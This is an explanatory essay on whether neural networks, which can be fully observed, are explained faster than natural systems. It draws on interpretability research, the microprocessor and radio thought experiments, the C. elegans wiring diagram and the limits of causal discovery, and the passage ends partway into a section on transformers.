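# Should engineered, fully observable systems be explained faster than natural ones?

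## What the claim says and what would make it true

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that no programmer wrote. An automatic procedure called training sets those numbers by working through examples and correcting errors. Neural networks translate text, label photographs and run chatbots, but the people who build them often cannot explain how a given network does what it does. Scientists have therefore begun to study networks much as they study brains. Unlike biologists studying a brain, though, they can read every number in a network at any moment, change any of them and run the network again.

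Some researchers conclude that puzzles about neural networks should be solved sooner than puzzles about nature. Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, expressed the idea behind this in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), where he wrote that he was sometimes struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's. Others answer that people grow these networks rather than design them, that the networks are vast, and that seeing a system isn't the same as understanding it.

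The claim predicts that the explanation lag will be shorter for engineered, fully observable systems than for natural ones. The explanation lag is the time between the first clear report of a puzzling phenomenon and an accepted explanation of it.

### Neural networks, weights and training

A network consists of many small units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with nerve cells. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. With two inputs the calculation is

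a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where x₁ and x₂ are the incoming numbers, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and b a further number that training sets and that usually counts among the weights. The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that particular input. Weights stay fixed from one input to the next, while activations change with every photograph or sentence. In a network that labels pictures, the first neurons take in the brightness of pixels and the last ones hold scores for "car" or "dog".

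Training starts from random weights. It runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats this with further examples, often for many thousands of steps. This process is called a training run. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run, and a seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A language model is trained the same way, with the next fragment of a text as the right answer.

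In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a trained network's weights to a compiled program, the file of machine instructions that a computer produces from code a person has written. The file contains everything the program does, but almost nobody can read it. Olah likes the comparison because reverse engineers do manage to work out such files. But it makes networks seem easier to explain than they are, because a trained network never had a readable source with a purpose for every line, as a compiled program did.

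### The argument in premises

Put as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. Researchers can read every variable in a trained network exactly, at any time, without disturbing it. This condition is full observability.
2. They can intervene on the network in any way they like, and ablation, which means removing or neutralising one part to see what changes, costs next to nothing.
3. They can repeat a run exactly.
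4. They have no evolutionary history to reconstruct, because the network came out of a training run that people set up and could record.

So, other things equal, a puzzle about a trained network should have a shorter explanation lag than a comparable puzzle about a natural system.

The fourth premise, unlike the rest, concerns how the system came to be the way it is. Biologists have to infer why the human eye has a blind spot from evidence in living species, embryos and fossils, whereas researchers can find out when a network acquired a behavior by testing its earlier checkpoints, if someone saved them.

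All four premises concern what researchers can do, while the conclusion concerns how long they take. The argument must therefore also assume that people wait a long time for explanations mainly because they cannot observe, intervene or repeat, though its proponents seldom state this. If the wait has some other cause, all four premises can be true and the conclusion still false. People are waiting for the system to become intelligible, which means that a person can grasp why it behaves as it does and predict what changes to it would do. Full observability may help make a system intelligible, but it is a separate condition.

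The phrase "other things equal" also has to cover the size of the two systems, the number of people working on each, and whether a compact explanation exists.

### Three meanings of "engineered"

Making a system, specifying it and understanding it are different things, although the word "engineered" suggests all three. All three apply to a suspension bridge, because an engineer chose where each cable would go and can work out what would happen without it. Breeders made dachshunds by choosing which dogs to mate, but nobody specified the dogs' genes, and the breeders knew nothing about them. Programmers may have specified every line of an old payroll system and then retired, leaving no one at the company who understands it.

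People specify the arrangement of a neural network's neurons, its training procedure and its data, but not its weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah pointed out that no human knows how to directly write a program that classifies images. People can instead write a network that becomes such a program once trained. A trained network is in this sense grown, because its makers wrote the procedure that produced it but not its internal workings.

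Researchers can read, alter and rerun a neural network because it is a digital file, not because people made it. A perfect digital copy of a mouse's brain, if one existed, would give them the same access, whereas a dachshund is no easier to inspect than a wolf, even though people bred it. Specifying a mechanism would help much more than having access to it. Someone who specifies a mechanism for a purpose has most of its explanation before it is switched on, so the lag for many puzzles about it is close to zero. The claim about neural networks seems plausible partly because bridges and clocks are normally specified in this way.

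### Location, mechanism and origin

An explanation can answer one of three questions: which part of the system is responsible for the phenomenon (location), how that part works (mechanism), or why the system came to have it (origin).

In an invented case, a hospital uses a network to rate photographs of moles, and in January a doctor reports that the scores rise whenever a ruler lies next to the mole. In February a researcher ablates groups of neurons and finds forty whose loss makes the effect vanish. By October she has traced the weights and found that early neurons respond to short parallel lines, the forty respond when such lines are evenly spaced, and their activations raise the score for "malignant". Two years after the doctor's report, somebody retrains the network from scratch on photographs with the rulers painted out and shows that the effect came from the original data, in which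 doctors had mostly measured the moles that worried them. For the same network, puzzle and people, the explanation lag is one month for location, nine months for mechanism and two years for origin.

People don't have to find the answers in that order. A dermatologist, for example, might have guessed the origin on the first day without knowing what a neuron in a network is.

Any comparison between engineered and natural systems therefore has to use the same grade of explanation for both. Neurologists have known since the nineteenth century that damage to a region of the left frontal lobe can leave a person unable to speak fluently, but they still can't fully explain how the brain produces a sentence. They solved that puzzle early if locating a responsible region is enough, but it is still open if an explanation has to give the mechanism. Someone who counts every responsible part found in a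 network as an explanation, but requires a mechanism from neuroscience, will conclude that networks are explained faster whatever the facts are.

### What makers know

The idea that makers have special knowledge of what they make is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1656 that we can prove things in geometry because we draw the lines and figures ourselves, and in political philosophy because we make the commonwealth ourselves. He thought we could learn only the possible causes of natural bodies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’ Philosophy of Science*, he reasoned that makers learn the causes by paying attention to what they do as they build. Gauthier's *Hobbes on Demonstration and Construction* quotes Hobbes's condition for proof, that the artist "does no more but deduce the consequences of his own operation".

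By that standard, the people who train a network have a maker's knowledge of the training procedure but not of the weights, because nobody can deduce the weights from the procedure and they have to run it to find out. Networks fall between Hobbes's two classes. Their construction can be observed, unlike that of natural bodies in Hobbes's account, but no one carried it out step by step knowing what each step was for.

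Giambattista Vico generalized the principle in 1710. He held that the true and the made are interchangeable, so only God knows nature, but humans can know the civil world of laws and customs. His example is an odd one to cite for engineered systems, because people made the civil world without anyone specifying it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)*, Vico thought that legislators who did what seemed useful were unknowingly doing the work of providence. He believed we could still know the civil world because its principles lie in our own minds, which nobody can assume about the weights of a network.

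In 1976 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came closer to the modern argument. Their paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* described each new program as an experiment that takes unusually few resources. Nobody has to build a hundred copies of a theorem prover to show statistically that it still can't handle the number of possible proofs. A few runs and a look at the program reveal the flaw, and the next attempt can begin. Newell and Simon wrote that programs are not black boxes, because people designed them and can open them up.

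Newell and Simon assume both access and specification there, but their confidence rested more on specification than on access. One can open a trained network as easily as a theorem prover, but nobody designed what is inside. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that networks were inscrutable black boxes, although anyone with a copy could print out every weight.

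In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small machines with a few sensors wired to motors, whose movements an onlooker would put down to aggression, love or even optimism. He drew from them a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a web page that accompanies a simulator of the machines, it is much harder to guess internal structure from behaviour alone than to create a structure that produces the behaviour. This law does not conflict with the claim that engineered, fully observable systems should be explained faster, because Braitenberg's analyst sees the machine only from outside, while his inventor knows the wiring because she did it.

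*From Bricks To Brains* (Dawson et al., 2010) describes a case in which building a system helped to explain a behaviour quickly. Female crickets find a mate by walking towards his song, and biologists usually assumed that they need one mechanism to locate the song and another to recognise it. Barbara Webb and her colleagues built a robot with four artificial neurons. Two of them each received sound from one side, excited the motor neuron on that side and inhibited the other motor neuron. The robot walked to the song. It did worse when the experimenters altered the timing of the song's syllables, and it picked out one song when several were playing, although it had no part for analysing songs. This selectivity came from the timing properties of the circuit, which the builders could see quickly because they had put in every part.

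A training procedure, not a person, produces the mechanism inside a trained network. Researchers have to analyze it afterwards, though they can look inside. Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) tested how much looking inside helps in a small experiment, described in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*. They built one of Braitenberg's vehicles from Lego, with two ultrasonic eyes, and connected it to a dish of living nerve cells. A program steered the robot away from obstacles by one rule, which used the order in which certain cells first fired after a signal. They then analyzed the robot as a physiologist might who did not know the rule and suspected that the total rate of firing carried the information. A statistical classifier that used only the firing rates picked the correct eye about 90 percent of the time. That result would have satisfied most physiologists, even though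 the robot actually steered by the order of firing.

Marom and colleagues stress that the imagined physiologist had practically unlimited access to the relevant data, but she did not intervene. If she had shuffled the cells' labels before passing the same spikes to the steering program, the firing rates would have stayed the same and the robot would have started to hit things. So the experiment counts against the first premise on its own and somewhat in favour of the second. But to try this, she would first have had to suspect that it mattered which cell fired when.

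### Olah's list

Olah's 2021 essay gives the fullest list of the advantages that neural network researchers have over neuroscientists. It includes six advantages and a bonus, though Olah says he knows little about neuroscience.

Two of the advantages concern what a researcher can observe. She can record how every neuron in an artificial network responds to millions of pictures, without noise or fatigue, and can record again if she needs different data. She also has all the connections and their strengths. Neuroscientists work for years to map which cells in a brain connect, and their maps still don't show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that studying the connections between neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in the weights. They used the term "circuit" for the connected parts that together carry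 out such an algorithm.

Two more concern intervention. In feature visualisation, a researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the picture step by step until it excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Whatever appears is there because it made the neuron respond. If a whole dog's head emerges, the neuron detects dogs' heads, and if only an ear emerges, it probably detects ears. Olah cautions that the constraints researchers add to keep the picture legible also influence what appears. Researchers can also silence neurons, force them on or rewrite single weights. Olah's examples include a group who removed trees from generated images by ablating neurons, and another who blinded a game-playing program to one enemy without affecting its other skills.

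Researchers everywhere can also study the same specimen. Neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, detects cars, and any laboratory can examine it. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell in a monkey soon loses access to it, because probes have to come out and animals die. Experiments on a network also hurt no animals and need no approval from a review board.

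The remaining advantage is smaller size, which has nothing to do with access. The primary visual cortex, or V1, the first region of the human cortex to process visual input, has about 150,000,000 neurons. Early vision in InceptionV1, generously defined, has about 1,000. At one hour per neuron, a researcher would need about half a working year to study the network's early vision and 75,000 years to study V1.

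Most of that gap comes from weight-tying. Designers of image networks make neurons that respond to different parts of the picture share the same weights. The detector for a vertical edge in the top left corner is therefore an exact copy of the one in the bottom right, and explaining one explains them all. Olah estimates that this reduces the number of neurons to explain in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. Without it, his 1,000 neurons would be about ten million, and V1 would be 15 times as large instead of 150,000 times. The comparison is sound, but it shows that a simple system is easier to explain than a complicated one, and it does not carry over to every network. In the 80,000 Hours interview of the same year, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 weights, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He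 was optimistic about closing this gap, in part because recurring patterns might simplify large networks the way weight-tying simplifies small ones.

None of the advantages Olah lists corresponds to the premise about evolutionary history. They help researchers locate the car detector and explain how it works, but they do little to explain why training produced it.

He still held this view in 2026, when he told Cosyne, a large annual conference of computational neuroscientists, that language models are easier to study than the brain, and that people who cannot work out the models probably cannot work out the brain either. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a report by a neuroscientist in the audience, accepts both points. But the neuroscientist recalls that Jonas and Kording asked in 2017 whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor and answered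 no, and says only "Maybe?" about chatbots.

### How much faster

Even if everything Olah lists is true, the effect on the explanation lag depends on how much of the lag is work that access can speed up. This dependence can be calculated with Amdahl's law, a simple formula that computer engineers use for programs in which only some parts can be made faster. Its application to research here is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

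Let p be the share of the lag that goes on experimental work, and let access make that work s times faster. A lag of length L then shrinks to (1 − p)L + pL/s. The first term is everything other than experiments, which takes as long as before. Dividing the old lag by the new one gives the overall gain:

gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the lag that is experimental work (p) | Experiments 10 times faster | Experiments 1,000 times faster | Experiments take no time |
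|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Making experiments a thousand times faster would cut a thirty-year lag to about fifteen years if experiments make up half of it, and to about three if they make up nine tenths. In the top row, going from ten times faster to infinitely faster saves only another year and a half, because faster experiments don't shorten the other half of the lag.

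Most of that other part is spent finding the right concepts. Marom's physiologist lacked the right idea, and ten times as many recordings would only have given her a more precise version of the wrong one. Olah describes the same problem in his own field. Researchers often do not know what functions a neuron might plausibly perform, so they cannot list two or three hypotheses and test between them. The neuron may also be the wrong unit for understanding a network, because researchers at Anthropic, quoted in the report from Cosyne, found that many neurons in language models respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Marom and colleagues note that a person who takes apart a man-made device usually knows beforehand which level of organisation matters, while a biologist does not. Researchers who study trained networks do not know this beforehand either.

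The formula probably underestimates the speedup because it treats thinking time as fixed. People find concepts partly by trying out bad ones, and a researcher who can test an idea in a morning will get through more of them than one who needs a grant and laboratory mice. If so, faster experiments also shorten some of the time spent on concepts. Nobody has measured p for neuroscience or for network research, so the size of this effect is a guess.

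The weak form of the claim is hard to deny. Whenever p is above zero and s is above one, the gain is above one, so explanations of comparable systems will come at least a little sooner where access is better. The strong form, that they come ten or a hundred times sooner, would be surprising. It requires that nearly all of the wait for explanations of natural systems was due to measurements people could not make.

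## Full observation and what it leaves unexplained

If explanations take a long time mainly because people cannot measure enough, people should be able to explain a system quickly when they can measure everything in it. Anyone who has the weights of a trained neural network can measure everything in it. The same is true of a simulation of a 1970s computer chip, on which two researchers tried out the methods of neuroscience.

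### What full observability covers

Control engineers use the word "observability" for something narrower. They call a system observable if someone who knows its equations can work out its internal state from its outputs over time. Take a cart that rolls along a track at constant speed. Its state consists of a position p and a velocity v, and one second changes the position by

p₁ = p₀ + v

An engineer who measures only a cart's position can calculate its velocity from two readings, because v = p₁ − p₀, so the cart is observable. If the engineer measures only velocity, the cart is not observable, because those readings never reveal its position. In a fully observable system, every variable can be read directly. Even the engineers' weaker form of observability would help neuroscientists, who usually record from a small share of an animal's cells and do not know the equations well enough to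 infer the rest.

Neither condition makes a system intelligible. The engineers' definition assumes that somebody already understands the cart well enough to write down its equation, and a system can be fully observable without anybody understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that despite such access, understanding neural networks "remains elusive". They think the variables worth knowing about are generally features rather than neurons or weights, and that researchers have to posit features and then look for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. Once somebody has identified a feature, its value is usually easy to calculate from the activations. Until then, a researcher can read every number in the network without noticing the features that an explanation would mention.

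Whether the first premise holds also depends on who is doing the research. Companies that sell access to a language model often keep its weights private. Outsiders can send in text and read the replies but cannot see the activations, so only the developer has full observation. Outsiders can study models with published weights instead, but the most capable models are mostly closed, and published weights often come without the training data or checkpoints. Every laboratory can examine Olah's car detector only because Google released the network that contains it. When someone reports a puzzling behaviour in a closed model, the explanation lag depends on whether the developer's researchers have time to study it or whether it also appears in an open model.

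### A radio and a chip

One way to test a research method is to try it on something other people already understand. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Lazebnik (2002) did this as a thought experiment about a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts. He imagined biologists who buy a large supply of working copies, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A postdoc happens to find a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to the aerial, which the field names the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere then shows that some radios play without the aerial and need a piece of graphite instead, and the two camps argue until somebody discovers the switch that selects between the aerial and the graphite.

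Eventually the biologists have a catalogue of every part, its connections and the effect of removing it. They can repair a radio with one visibly burnt-out part, but probably not one with several parts out of tune, because tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections.

Lazebnik blamed the biologists' trouble with the radio on their language. An engineer's circuit diagram gives the value of each component, and anyone trained to read it can recognise an amplifier, even in an unfamiliar device. But his biologists also lacked data, because they never measured how the parts were tuned. The thought experiment therefore does not separate the effect of missing concepts from the effect of missing measurements.

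Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that neuroscientists could not tell whether their methods of analysis worked until they had much larger datasets, and could not tell whether those datasets would be useful until they had methods they trusted. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) separated the two problems by studying a chip. They had all the data about it and could compare their results with its known design.

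The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casing in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its computations. A simulator built from this wiring gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviours of an animal, and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so the chip only started the games and drew the pictures.

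They also knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

### What the analyses returned

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the wiring around three registers, using an algorithm that sorts parts into types by their connections. It found transistors that hold a stored value, others that mostly invert a signal, and others that control the registers' access to a shared line. These groups are meaningful, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and neuroscientists have no algorithm for working out from such groups what the circuit computes.

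Then they damaged the transistors one at a time, forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist who found 186 parts that each mattered to only one behaviour might claim to have discovered "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor belongs to a simple device such as an adder, and losing it presumably stops only one game when no other game's start-up code needs that device in the same way. Testing three other games would probably produce a different list.

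Jonas and Kording next treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and compared each transistor's switching rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists routinely characterise cells by such tuning curves. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of them, and know from the design that none is directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect that the rates simply changed from one stage of the game to the next.

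Correlations were just as hard to interpret. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent predicted the group's joint patterns very poorly. Recordings from nerve cells show the same combination, which researchers often study in the hope of learning how the cells interact. They can learn little from it, because a chip with very simple interactions also produces it. Activity averaged over whole regions of the chip also showed rhythms that looked like brain waves, and these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

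Two analyses came closer to describing the chip's design. One tested whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. It also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. The other, dimensionality reduction, compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six underlying signals. One followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but Jonas and Kording identified them by comparing the six signals with 25 whose purpose they already knew, and knowing that a chip has a clock doesn't explain how it adds.

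Most of these methods summarise how transistors behave while a game runs. An adder doesn't stand out in such a summary, because its transistors' activity depends on what the game is calculating at that moment. To find the adder, somebody has to check whether some group of transistors always outputs the sum of its inputs, and nobody would check that without having thought of binary addition. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them.

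Chip engineers routinely work out what an unfamiliar chip does from photographs of its silicon, because they know what a gate looks like and what designers build from gates. The methods of neuroscience recovered little from the same kind of data. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) therefore argues that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. Researchers who study trained networks have no such theory either, and their networks can be far larger. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 175 billion weights, compared with 3,510 transistors for the chip in the study.

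### Whether better methods would have worked

Neuroscientists disagreed about the result. When Jonas presented it at an MIT workshop, some told him they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier but never got around to it, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. One natural objection is that the methods were weak and the conditions unfavourable.

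Jonas and Kording concede much of this. They call their tools classic and think that methods that look explicitly for a hierarchy, or combine data from several processors, might do better. They also concede that the games were a poor choice for finding out what a part does. If the chip had done the same addition at every step, damaging its transistors would have shown which ones addition needs. They kept to the games because biologists cannot make an animal's brain perform only one operation.

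That restriction was fair in a test of neuroscience, but researchers who study neural networks can feed a network any input they like, including a million sums in a row. The failure on the chip therefore somewhat understates what people can do when they have full observation and choose the inputs.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests another method, modelled on experiments in which neuroscientists stimulated small groups of cells in young zebrafish and watched the rest of the brain respond. A researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor until she knew how it worked, then do the same to a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then to a small circuit to discover the adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, these findings might provide a description that satisfies an engineer.

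Benster's method might well work, but his researcher has to know which handful of transistors to stimulate. There are more than six trillion ways to choose four transistors out of 3,510. The wiring diagram rules out nearly all of them, but at each later stage she has to decide again what counts as a unit. Benster grants that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them. His method also relies on intervention, so it does not support the idea that observation is enough.

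The study tells us more about what observation lacks than about how long an explanation takes. Two people applied a set of standard methods and reported the results in one paper, whereas a field that got such results would go on to try other ideas. They could also damage every part of their specimen in a computer simulation, which no one can do with a live mouse. In terms of Amdahl's law, this made the experimental work much faster but did not speed up the search for concepts.

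### The worm with the published wiring

The roundworm *C. elegans* often comes up in the same discussions because biologists have known its wiring for decades but still cannot fully explain its behaviour, even though it has only 302 neurons. John White, Eileen Southgate, J. N. Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the wiring in 1986, after a decade of work in which people traced the cells with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026).

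But the worm differs from the chip because its wiring diagram never came close to full observation. Like the brain maps that Olah mentions, the diagram did not give the weight of each connection, and often not even its sign. It was also incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes a major gap in the connections of the ventral nerve cord, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that some neurons were representative of others. No wiring diagram shows the signals that worm neurons send by releasing neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the tissue and can affect cells with no direct connection to the sender.

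In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured signaling that the worm's wiring diagram does not capture. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active, then stimulated the neurons one at a time and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment on a model built from the wiring, using gene activity to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

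The model correctly predicted that some pairs would respond more strongly than others, but it did badly overall. Its R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to fit their own measurements, the agreement improved but remained poor, so the missing weights were only part of the problem. The wiring predicted the signals somewhat better in mutant worms that lack a protein needed for releasing neuropeptides. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak connections, yet many cells responded when the researchers stimulated it. In the mutants, three cell types that should not respond to RID, judging by the wiring, lost most or all of their response.

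These measurements are limited because the worms were immobilised and came from a strain that moves much more slowly than wild worms. The model also depends on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. Still, the atlas predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did.

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of which neurons can signal to which by neuropeptide. The network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons biologists had hardly studied. *CeDNe*, a software framework for combining such data, draws on further atlases of gene expression, neurotransmitters and recorded activity. Without stimulation, the model in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* settles into a state that favours crawling forwards. But the explanation of the worm's nervous system is still far from complete.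 In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a simulation based on the wiring sorts the neurons into groups that differ meaningfully from those in the measured signals.

The decades since 1986 are therefore evidence of how partial observation limits explanation. They don't count against the first premise and, if anything, support it a little, because the predictions improved as the measurements did. Biologists can sometimes learn a great deal from wiring alone. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a group of cells in the fruit fly's visual system that researchers predicted, from the connections, would help detect shapes, and later recordings confirmed the prediction. But the worm can't show what would happen if biologists could observe everything, and the chip is better evidence on that question.

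### Public steps and no shortcut

Cryptographers design hash functions and can observe them fully, but they can answer at least one simple question about them only by trial and error. A hash function turns any file into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. The standard function SHA-256 produces 256 bits by repeatedly shifting, mixing and adding the bits of the input. Every step is public, and anyone can print every intermediate value.

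Suppose somebody wants an input whose fingerprint starts with n zeros. Each bit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so a random input has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ, and on average the search takes

2ⁿ trials

Getting ten zeros takes about a thousand trials. A computer making a billion trials a second would need about 18 minutes for forty zeros and about 38 million years for eighty. Nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible, but cryptographers have looked for one since 2001, and Bitcoin would be less secure if they found one.

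The designers can explain why each step is there, so the function is intelligible in most respects. But if they change one letter of the input, they have to run the function to learn the output. The question of whether any prompt would make a language model reveal a password has the same form, and reading all the weights does not by itself answer it.

The comparison with hash functions is limited, because cryptographers designed them to be hard to invert. Changing one bit of the input alters about half the bits of the output, so an input that is nearly right gives no hint about what to try next. Training could not work on such a system, because it depends on small changes that bring small improvements. Researchers use the same property in feature visualisation. Trained networks must therefore have more usable structure than a hash function, though this doesn't establish how far that structure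 can be compressed into a short explanation. Hash functions still show that we can see every step of a computation and be unable to answer some questions about it.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

Full observation could also leave researchers with too many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough that they could check thousands of possible explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Simpler logical steps can produce this result in more than one way. A network might check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is,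 and output 1 if either is true.

Researchers usually search for an explanation in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. They first looked for circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

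The researchers then reversed the order, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be running. To test a place, they replaced its activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would if the algorithm were running there. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

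Most of these explanations are incompatible in that they answer the same question at the same level of detail but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. More recording could not decide between them, since the researchers could already see every neuron and knew the right answer for every combination of inputs. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either. When the researchers increased each middle layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this comparison had exactly one. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network then had less spare capacity.

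How serious this is depends on what a circuit is supposed to show. If a researcher claims only that certain neurons are enough to compute XOR, then 85 such claims can all be true. They conflict only if each circuit is supposed to be how the whole network computes XOR, and a test that removes everything outside the circuit cannot establish that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a single best account of what a network does, and they ask that an explanation match the activations at each layer, not just the final output. A stricter standard like this might eliminate many of the candidates. But researchers in the field rely on the tests that Méloux and colleagues used, and the test with swapped activations already checks activations inside the network.

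Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from large language models, and that the problem may not occur in the larger models. If it doesn't, they think someone should explain why. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They mention a more relaxed view, that several explanations are acceptable as long as each lets people predict and control the network.

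That view would shorten explanation lags, because the wait would end as soon as one useful explanation passed the tests. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses would have to wait until researchers agreed on a test that could tell the candidate algorithms apart.

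## Unlimited interventions and cheap ablation

Marom's imaginary physiologist could have discovered her mistake by shuffling the cells' labels. An intervention like this can settle a question that recordings leave open, and in a neural network it often takes less than a second. But a researcher still has to choose among an enormous number of possible interventions.

### Eleven experiments instead of a thousand

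Suppose someone records three variables, A, B and C. All three are correlated, but once she knows B, also knowing A doesn't help her predict C. A might influence B, which influences C. C might influence B, which influences A. Or B might influence both A and C. All three arrangements produce the same pattern, so she can't distinguish them by recording more data. But if she sets A at random and B changes with it, she can rule out all but the first.

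Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among N variables. Randomising a variable removes other variables' influence on it, but not its influence on them. To determine how two variables are linked, a researcher needs either one experiment that randomises only one of them and another that randomises neither, or one that randomises only the first and another that randomises only the second. An experiment that randomises both reveals nothing about the link between them.

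If she can randomise only one variable at a time, she needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case. If she can randomise as many as she likes, she needs only

log₂N + 1

For 1,024 variables, 11 experiments are enough, instead of 1,023. Each variable gets a different ten-digit binary label. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one of these ten experiments randomises one variable and not the other. An eleventh experiment, with no randomisation, shows which pairs are linked at all.

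The proof assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones, that there are no feedback loops, and that the data show exactly which variables depend on which. Brains violate all three assumptions. A neural network comes close to meeting them, because every variable is recorded and signals in a single pass run only from input to output.

But nobody needs to run these experiments on a trained network, because its code and weights already contain every causal link. Eberhardt and colleagues point out that their bounds don't apply when prior knowledge narrows the possible graphs, and here it leaves only one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this as almost the opposite of most causal research, because researchers know the network's causal model with complete certainty, but the model has an enormous number of parameters with no obvious meaning.

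Researchers still lack a useful higher-level description that groups the variables and explains what each group does. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between levels with a cash register. It can be described by what it does (it adds), by its procedure (it adds the rightmost digits first and carries), or by the gears or chips that do this. A network's causal graph is like the description of the gears. Eberhardt's theorems take a list of variables as given, so they can't be used to determine which variables are worth including.

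### Zero, mean and patch

Most experiments of this kind concern transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer adds its output to a running total. The model uses the final total to score every possible next word. Components called attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. GPT-2 small, a widely studied model from 2019, has 144 of them.

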